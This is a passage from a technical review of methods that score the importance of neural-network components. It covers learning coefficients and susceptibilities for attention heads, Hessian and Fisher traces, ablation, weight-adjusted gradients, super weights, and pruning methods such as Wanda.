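The estimate is roughly 0.075 times the curvature in directions where the curvature is much less than 6.7, and it levels off at 1/2 where the curvature is much greater. On a quadratic loss, the estimate for a head is therefore a sum over directions, in which each direction's contribution increases with its curvature but cannot exceed 1/2.

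### Sixteen heads during training

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. It lacks the other processing layers that most language models have. They trained it for about 50,000 steps to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. All the heads have the same shape, so size can't explain differences in their scores, as it could in the pendulum controller.

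To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and looked at the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and one attends to the current token. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which copy repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and raises the probability of "B". The other eleven heads, which they call multigram heads, help to predict common combinations of tokens, such as "prevent … from".

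The heads' estimated coefficients start out similar and diverge during training. When Wang and colleagues grouped the coefficient curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups largely matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, two clusters separated the induction heads from the multigram heads exactly. In the first layer, one multigram head fell into the same cluster as the previous-token and current-token heads. With only eight curves per layer, the usual measures of cluster quality weren't informative, so they chose the number of clusters by eye.

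The grouping seems to hold across training runs. Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random seeds, and the clusters fitted to the first model classified most of the new heads correctly. The errors were in the first layer, where, for example, one previous-token head fell into the current-token cluster.

By the end of training, the multigram heads that had memorised the most combinations had the highest coefficients in the second layer. The induction heads and a bracket-matching head had low coefficients. An induction head follows one rule for any pair of tokens, which probably takes little information to specify, whereas a multigram head has to store many separate combinations, each of which further restricts its weights.

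But the model may still depend on a head with a low coefficient. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier tokens to predict later ones better. Wang and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so a drop in this number means more in-context learning. One of the two induction heads formed several thousand training steps before the other. With one ablated, the drop came when the other formed.

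Each induction head can therefore support some in-context learning without the other. Ablating only one probably understates how much the model relies on the pair, as with C and D in the regression.

The coefficient also depends on the data. On general text, the two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients. On computer code, which is full of repeated names and syntax, the induction heads ranked above the multigram heads in the same layer, and one induction head ranked well above the other. Ablating that head did the most damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which fits its higher coefficient on code.

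### Comparison with curvature

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries. Wang and colleagues estimated it for each head without building the matrix. They drew vectors $v$ whose entries were randomly +1 or −1 and averaged $v^\top Hv$. For C and D in the regression, $v^\top Hv$ is 15.92 if the signs match and 0.08 if they differ. The average is 8, which is the sum of their two curvatures.

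The table compares the trace with the coefficient over the five stages of training.

| Stage | What the model learns | Single heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common pairs of tokens | The two scores change together | Trace marks the end of the stage |
| 2 | Longer combinations | The two scores change together | Trace misses the end of the stage |
| 3 | Attending to the previous token | Less reliable agreement | Trace marks the end of the stage |
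| 4 | Induction | Less reliable agreement | Not reported |
| 5 | Training converges | The two scores change together | Trace keeps rising, coefficient mostly levels off |

Agreement is weakest while the heads needed for induction are forming. The trace also groups the heads less clearly. In the second layer, one induction head has a curve much like those of the multigram heads, while the other stands out only because it peaks later. On code, the traces were too noisy to draw a conclusion from.

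The cap on each direction's contribution to the estimated coefficient could explain the disagreement in the last stage. If the curvature in one direction rises from 500 to 5,000, the trace rises by 4,500, but the coefficient rises by only about 0.006. A few directions with very high curvature can therefore dominate the trace while having little effect on the coefficient.

Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the two scores is meaningful because the methods are so different. The trace uses second derivatives at one point and the coefficient uses first derivatives at many points, so both methods are unlikely to make the same estimation error. The scores are still not independent measures of importance, because on a quadratic loss both depend on the same curvatures.

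The study computed only the trace of the Fisher information for the whole model, so it doesn't show how Fisher scores would rank the heads. It used text generated by the model itself, which gives the true Fisher information rather than the empirical version. The Fisher trace followed much the same curve as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because the study had to generate new text at every stage of training.

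The rank of the Hessian, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, has a firmer theoretical link to the coefficient. At a minimum of the loss, the coefficient is at least half the rank. For $w^2$ this lower bound is 1/2, which equals the coefficient. For $w^4$ the bound is 0, and the coefficient of 1/4 comes entirely from the fourth-order term.

The rank is hard to estimate because the result depends on which curvatures are treated as zero. In one version, Wang and colleagues counted only curvatures above 500, when the largest was about 5,000. With the same threshold of 10% of the maximum, the four-weight regression would have an estimated rank of 1 instead of 4. Wang and colleagues consider their results inconclusive, because the estimates missed stages of training that other methods detected and varied with how the threshold was set.

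### Comparison with ablation

Wang and colleagues also ablated each head by setting its output to zero, by replacing it with the head's average output, and by replacing it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. The last method, called resampling, separated the types of head most clearly.

At the end of training, resampling ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the coefficient did, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order. Wang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so it isn't clear how closely the rankings agree. The result suggests that replacing one induction head's output raises the average loss relatively little, even though both induction heads matter for in-context learning. Only some tokens continue a repeated pattern, and the other induction head can probably predict many of those.

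This agreement doesn't make the coefficient a measure of reliance. Removing the weight raises the earlier losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-1)^4$ by 1 each, though their coefficients differ, and raises $100(w-1)^2$ by 100, though its coefficient is the same as that of $(w-1)^2$. The agreement may come from the estimator, which Wang and colleagues describe as a kind of ablation because it measures the average damage from disturbing a head's weights. At their settings, a steeper loss raises the estimate in most directions, though it wouldn't change the exact coefficient.

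The two methods differ more during training. The ablation scores of the previous-token heads and one of the induction heads rise in the fourth stage, as expected if the model is starting to use them for induction. The other induction head and the current-token head are easier to identify from their coefficients. One first-layer head, which attends to spaces early in training and later becomes an ordinary multigram head, stands out more clearly in the ablation scores than in the coefficient curves.

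### Susceptibilities

The same samples can show which predictions get worse when a head changes. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibility, which measures how a component's average loss under the posterior changes when the data change slightly. It is closely related to the rate at which the component's learning coefficient changes as the data shift.

They used the same 16-head model. For a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, let $\Delta$ be the loss on that token minus the average loss over all tokens. Let $\phi$ be the rise in average loss above its trained value. The susceptibility of component $C$ is

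$$\chi = -\mathbb{E}_C[\phi\,\Delta]+\mathbb{E}_C[\phi]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\Delta]$$

The averages marked $C$ use samples in which only that component's weights vary, and the one marked "all" uses samples in which every weight varies. If they all used the same samples, the score would be an ordinary covariance with its sign reversed. It would be negative if the changes to a head that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more. After subtracting each head's average score over all tokens, Baker and colleagues read a negative score as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive score as a sign that the head suppresses it.

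The choice of samples for the last average can change the sign of the score. Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise $\Delta$ by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Using the head's own samples throughout gives a score of $-0.033+0.1\times0.2=-0.013$, so the head appears to help. If varying all the weights raises $\Delta$ by 2 on average, using that value for the last average changes the score to $-0.033+0.1\times2=0.167$, and the same head appears to suppress the token.

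This may explain why the scores hardly distinguish between heads. Baker and colleagues made a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, rescaled so that every head had the same spread. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. The first pattern was almost the same for every head and accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second.

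The average over all weights is the same for every head. The formula multiplies this average by a constant for each head, and rescaling the columns removes most of that constant's effect. The remainder could easily be the shared pattern.

Baker and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. Scores are mostly positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated patterns, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Tokens in the first group are often easy to predict, so their loss has more room to rise when the whole model is disturbed. The pattern could therefore reflect how fragile each prediction is and provide little information about any particular head.

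The second pattern separates the heads by function, with the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head on one side and the remaining heads on the other. Baker and colleagues found this in all four models they trained. But the pattern accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so most of a head's raw susceptibility has little to do with this distinction.

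Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities, token by token, with the effect of setting a head's output to zero. The correlation was negligible for two heads on two datasets, one of code and one of mathematics problems. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities add information that ablation doesn't provide. It also means the scores don't indicate which tokens the model will predict less well when a head is removed. A low correlation would be expected if most of the variation in susceptibilities is common to all heads, because an ablation affects one head at a time.

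Experiments that act on the scores give better evidence that they capture something real. *Patterning* (2026) used susceptibilities to find the tokens that most strongly engage the induction heads and their supporting heads. Giving those tokens more or less weight in training changed how that group of heads formed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extended the approach to reward models, which rate a language model's answers, including one with 9 billion parameters. These experiments test whether susceptibilities can guide training, but not whether a model relies on the components with large susceptibilities.

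### Gaussian noise in place of posterior samples

Sampling from a posterior would be unnecessary if random noise gave the same scores. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, divided into 32 components. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, first with posterior samples and then with $n\beta$ set to zero. Setting $n\beta$ to zero removes the loss from the sampling formula and leaves Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction.

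| | Posterior samples | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters of tokens | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |

Under Gaussian noise, the scores of different components were much more strongly correlated than under posterior sampling, so the components were harder to tell apart. Some distinctions between tokens also disappeared, such as the one between opening and closing quotation marks.

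The shape of the loss therefore affects the results, as Gordon and colleagues conclude. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the noise's shape rather than its size, because they left $\gamma$ at 300, and removing the loss term also let the weights move further in steep directions. A stricter test would scale the Gaussian noise until it raised the average loss as much as the posterior samples do.

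The test also can't show that terms beyond the curvature matter. Even on a quadratic loss, posterior samples would differ from uniform noise because they spread less in directions of high curvature. A Gaussian whose width followed the curvature, as in a Laplace approximation, would be a better comparison for that purpose.

### Reliability of the samples

The theory behind the estimator assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum. Wang and colleagues say there is no clear way to check this, and it is unlikely to hold during training, when they made most of their estimates. The error can be large. If the loss is $w^2$ and training has only reached $w=1$, samples drawn with their settings centre on 0.77, where the loss is lower. The estimate is then about −12, although a true coefficient can't be negative.

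The sampler's settings also affect the results. Wang and colleagues saw small shifts in the apparent boundaries between training stages, which they attributed mainly to raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30. The pull towards the trained weights also needs tuning, because samples can drift into neighbouring minima if it is too weak, while too strong a pull keeps them from covering all of the current minimum.

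A step size that suits flat directions can be too large for steep ones. On a quadratic loss, with the step size Wang and colleagues used, each step overshoots by more than the last in any direction where the curvature is above about 127. The largest curvature they found for the whole model was about 5,000. It may be much lower within a single head, but the samples could still be inaccurate in the steepest directions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that some of its sampling runs diverged under the chosen settings.

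Researchers can check the estimates only in networks simple enough that the true coefficients are known. The main examples are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and the samplers that adapt the step size to each weight did best. Gordon and colleagues used an adaptive sampler, while Wang and colleagues and Baker and colleagues used the plain version without this adaptation.

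No true values are available for transformers, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that the sizes of their estimates are accurate, but they expect the order of the heads to be right. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. In November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* still chose the step size, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ by trying a range of values and looking for stable sampling, which doesn't guarantee accurate estimates.

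Sampling also takes far more computation than Michel and colleagues' gradient score, because each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues estimate that scoring all 384 heads at a single point in training costs about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

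## Large language models: the few weights whose removal breaks the model

Posterior sampling takes too much computation to score individual weights in a model with billions of them, but one backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used these slopes in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* to look for very small sets of weights whose removal makes a language model fail.

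### Weight-adjusted gradients

Their score for a weight $w_i$ is minus the weight times its gradient:

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The score measures how the loss responds to a percentage change in the weight. Multiplying $w_i$ by $1+\epsilon$ changes the weight by $\epsilon w_i$ and the loss by about $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{WAG}_i$. If the weight is 2 and its slope is −0.3, the score is 0.6, and raising the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.006. Equivalently, the score is minus the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's absolute value.

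Removing a weight is a change of −100%, so $\epsilon=-1$ and the predicted change in loss is the score itself. The weight-adjusted gradient is therefore the existing first-order estimate of how removal affects the loss, which Michel and colleagues applied to whole attention heads. Datta and colleagues keep the sign, which most earlier users dropped, and test both ends of the ranking. Removing the highest-scoring weights should raise the loss most, and removing the lowest-scoring should reduce it.

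### Masking a few thousand weights

Datta and colleagues tested LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, which have about 3, 4 and 12 billion weights. They first trained each model further on programming, mathematics or commonsense questions. They then computed the scores on the same task's test data and ranked all the weights in the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention and process each token separately, in a single list. Finally, they masked the top-ranked weights by setting them to zero and had the model write out its answers.

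Masking about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, cut LLaMA3.2-3B's scores to near zero on most of the four tests. The other two models also collapsed or began to collapse before the masked share reached 2 per million. Masking the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by weight value alone did far less damage. With 8,000 weights chosen by absolute score and masked, Qwen3-4B responded to a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. All six versions masked by weight value or gradient solved the problem.

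The masking experiments, including those in the appendices, have no random, Fisher or second-order baseline. Random masking would almost certainly have had no noticeable effect at this scale, so the missing Fisher and second-order baselines matter more. Datta and colleagues did test a second-order score, Hassibi and Stork's, for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. They kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups at 16 bits and cut the rest to 4. Averaged over two programming tests, LLaMA3.2-3B solved 35.2% of problems when they chose the 16-bit groups by absolute weight-adjusted gradient, 34.8% with Hassibi and Stork's score and 29.2% with a random choice. For Gemma3-12B, the figures were 53.3%, 52.4% and 52.3%. The leads over the second-order score are smaller than the standard errors, so that score might find the critical weights just as well.

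Masking the lowest-scoring weights also ruined the models, although the first-order estimate predicts that it would help. Curvature could explain this. Suppose a weight is 1, its best value is 0.9 and the loss is $50(w-0.9)^2$. The slope is 10, so the score, which is the predicted change in loss on removal, is −10. But the loss starts at only 0.5, and removal raises it to 40.5. If the best value is 1.1 instead, the score is +10 and removal raises the loss by 60. Both ends of the ranking can therefore contain large weights in directions of high curvature. Diagonal Hessian saliency measures this combination directly and is 50 in both cases.

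Datta and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about small percentage changes to the weights. The theorem shows what the score measures, but it doesn't explain why these models fail. According to the theorem, the most harmful small change of a given total size shrinks the weights with positive scores and enlarges those with negative scores. Masking the lowest-scoring weights sets negative-scoring weights to zero instead of enlarging them, and this 100% change is too large for the theorem to apply.

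### Last layers or middle layers

Which layers matter most in the study depends on whether one looks at the most extreme weights or the average absolute score. The 2 per million most extreme weights lie mostly in the last layers, whatever the task. In Gemma3-12B, a single late layer of 224 million weights contains up to 6,665 of them, compared with about 450 if they were spread evenly. But the average absolute score is highest in early and middle layers. It peaks in the middle for programming and mathematics and earlier for commonsense questions, and each task's peak is at about the same relative depth in all three models.

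Both can be true because a few extreme values have little effect on an average over many weights. Suppose two layers have a million weights each. In the first, every weight has an absolute score of 0.001. In the second, ten weights score 5 and the rest score 0.0001. The second layer contains all ten of the most extreme weights, but its average is only 0.00015. If the scores are squared before averaging, the second layer ranks higher, with 0.00025 against 0.000001 for the first.

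The signed average is useless for ranking layers because positive and negative scores cancel, leaving it close to zero in every layer.

Datta and colleagues also use the score to choose layers for other purposes, such as editing a fact. They rank all the weights by score and average the ranks within each layer. In the example, the first layer's average rank is about 1.5 million out of 2 million and the second's is about 0.5 million. Raising each of the ten extreme scores from 5 to 5,000 wouldn't change either average, so the layers they select don't necessarily contain the weights whose removal breaks the model.

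Average Fisher scores give a third pattern. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averaged the empirical Fisher over each layer of two Llama-3.2 models, using mathematics and programming data. The averages were generally high in the first layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end. Some disagreement with the average weight-adjusted gradient is expected, because Fisher scores square the slopes and leave out the size of the weights. A few very large slopes in the last layers could explain the rise there.

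### Super weights

Removing far fewer than 1,500 weights can break a model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing one weight is enough to break Llama-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
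|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight, restore its activation | 50.1 | 721 |

Removing the super weight raises the loss by 5.4 per token, compared with 0.07 for removing the 7,000 others. Some of those 7,000 are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't identify it.

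Yu and colleagues found these weights without gradients. They ran one prompt through the model and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of each feed-forward layer's down projection, the matrix whose output is added to the token's vector. If input $k$ and output $j$ both spike in the same layer, the product of input $k$ and the weight $w_{jk}$ probably accounts for most of that output. They removed this weight and repeated the search until the large spikes were mostly gone.

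The spike that a super weight creates travels through the skip connections to the end of the network, keeping the same size and position whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%. Putting the spike back by hand recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

Most super weights lie in early layers. Counting from zero, Llama-7B has its super weight in layer 2 and Mistral-7B in layer 1, although the list for OLMo-7B includes one in layer 24 of 32. The extreme weight-adjusted gradients follow nearly the reverse pattern. However, the two results come from different models, and Datta and colleagues don't check whether their sets include any super weights.

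A gradient could easily miss a super weight. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that modest increases improved accuracy very slightly. If the loss also changes little near the trained value, the weight-adjusted gradient will be small even though removing the weight is disastrous. An attention head whose softmax has saturated has a small gradient for a similar reason.

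Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. In five, they removed between one and six known super weights, which destroyed the model's predictions each time. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. In the other five, including Llama-3.2-3B, they removed the two largest weights, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the result only shows that the largest weights in those five models aren't critical. A search for activation spikes might have found super weights there.

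### Wanda

Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also relies on activations. It scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|$$

where $\|x_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of that input over some sample text. For each output separately, it deletes the weights with the lowest scores. This needs only forward passes, and the remaining weights stay as they are.

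Wanda's score is proportional to the Fisher distance in the four-weight regression, and the two are also close in a deep network. On one token, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight $w_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $i$. If the two factors vary independently, the Fisher distance (with the empirical Fisher) is proportional to $|w_{ij}|$ times the typical size of $x_j$ times the typical size of $\delta_i$. Wanda's score omits the last factor, which is the same for every weight leading to one output, so the two scores rank those weights in the same order.

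In 2023, Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining, and the model averaged 54.2% on seven tests, compared with 46.9% after magnitude pruning and 60.0% for the intact model. SparseGPT, which uses Hassibi and Stork's approach within each layer and adjusts the remaining weights, reached 54.9%. On LLaMA-65B, pruning with Wanda lowered the average by 0.3 points.

Magnitude scores don't account for inputs, and in large language models a few inputs are around 100 times as large as the rest. A super weight is unusually large and multiplies an unusually large input. Wanda, which uses both sizes, should therefore score it very highly and keep it, even if its gradient is close to zero.

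### Gradient and Fisher scores on the same model

Recent comparisons suggest that whether slopes of opposite sign can cancel matters more than the choice between a gradient and a Fisher score. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) used four scores to decide which of a language model's weights to protect during quantization, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the harder of two settings, the model scored 42.7% with absolute gradients, 41.8% with the empirical Fisher, 34.2% with signed gradients and 33.0% with weight size. In the easier setting, the results for absolute gradients and the empirical Fisher were within 0.2 points of each other.

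*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) found the same problem with cancellation when pruning LLaMA-2-7B. With 90% of the weights removed, perplexity was 21.0 when the score used the mean absolute gradient and 33.2 when it averaged signed gradients first. Magnitude pruning gave 32.6. With half the weights removed, the signed average was clearly the worst of the three. The weight-adjusted gradient also calls for caution, because averaging its signed values over examples allows the same cancellation.

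An older comparison favoured Fisher scores more clearly. In *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compressed BERT by replacing its matrices with products of smaller ones, chosen to match the important weights most closely. Before retraining, the average score over eight tasks was 69.3 with Fisher weighting and 59.7 with a first-order score. Giving every weight in a row the same Fisher value lowered the average to 58.2, so scoring weights individually mattered as much as the kind of score used.

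Curvature may add information that magnitude and gradients don't provide. On OPT-125M, a small language model, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared magnitude, weight times gradient and a second-order score that uses curvature. The second-order score consistently gave the lowest perplexity. With 90% of the weights removed, ranking the weights of all layers together instead of layer by layer lowered perplexity by 0.65 for the second-order score but raised it by 7.17 for magnitude, whose rankings depend on the scale of each matrix.

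### Choosing which weights to train

Fisher scores are also used at this scale to choose which weights to train on a new task. In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) computed the Fisher information of every weight in BERT-large on the new task and trained only the 0.5% with the highest scores. Because the method deletes no weights, the score can leave out each weight's size. The same is true of EWC, although it holds high-scoring weights still instead of training them.

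Training only the chosen 0.5% of weights gave an average score of 82.6 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, compared with 82.5 for training every weight and 76.8 for training a random 0.5%. True and empirical Fisher scores worked equally well, and 32 examples were enough to compute either. In a related test that kept the fine-tuned values of half the weights and reset the rest, *Fishers for Free?* got almost the same results when it used the squared-gradient average that the optimiser already stores instead of Fisher scores.

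Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, compared Fisher and gradient rankings directly on Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient size, compared with 1% expected by chance. They also proved that

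$$|g_i| \le \sigma\sqrt{F_{ii}}$$

where $g_i$ is the expected gradient of the reward and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of rewards among the model's answers to one question. If half the answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so a weight with Fisher information of 0.0004 can have a gradient of at most 0.01.

The limit applies in only one direction, because a weight that affects the wording of answers but not their correctness can have high Fisher information and zero gradient. The two rankings should therefore differ even with perfect estimates. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher information gave 85% of the improvement from training every weight, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Both did much better than training the same number of randomly chosen weights. The experiment didn't include weights chosen by gradient, so it doesn't show which score is better for choosing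 weights to train.

Weights whose removal breaks a model may be poor ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights from the down projections raised accuracy to 64%, though in a single run. Subramanian and colleagues call the largest weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the largest weights were simply large.

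### Breaking a model and locating an ability

A model may need a weight to pass a test even if the weight doesn't store the ability the test measures. Removing Llama-7B's super weight makes common words and punctuation much more likely regardless of the prompt. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9%. The damaged model fails because it can't turn what it has computed into sensible predictions on almost any subject, not because the missing weight stored the fact that winters are cold.

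Most of the failures that Datta and colleagues show also look general. The masked model repeats a name or writes empty comments instead of a program. In one more specific failure, Qwen3-4B with its lowest-scoring weights masked stays fluent but divides Greg's money among three children instead of four. A single wrong answer is little evidence that those weights handle counting.

A better test would mask the weights chosen on mathematics data and measure programming, and vice versa. If each mask mainly damaged the task used to choose it, the weights would at least be specific to that task. Datta and colleagues report results for each mask only on its own task. On every task, the chosen weights are concentrated in the last layers, which suggests that the masks may damage something all the tasks need.

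Their experiment on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen facts, comes closer to testing where facts are stored. They updated only the 75% of layers with the highest average rank on those facts. The models generally forgot more than when every layer was updated, and usually kept more of their other abilities. But they didn't try a random 75% of layers, so the improvement may come from changing fewer layers, wherever the facts are stored.
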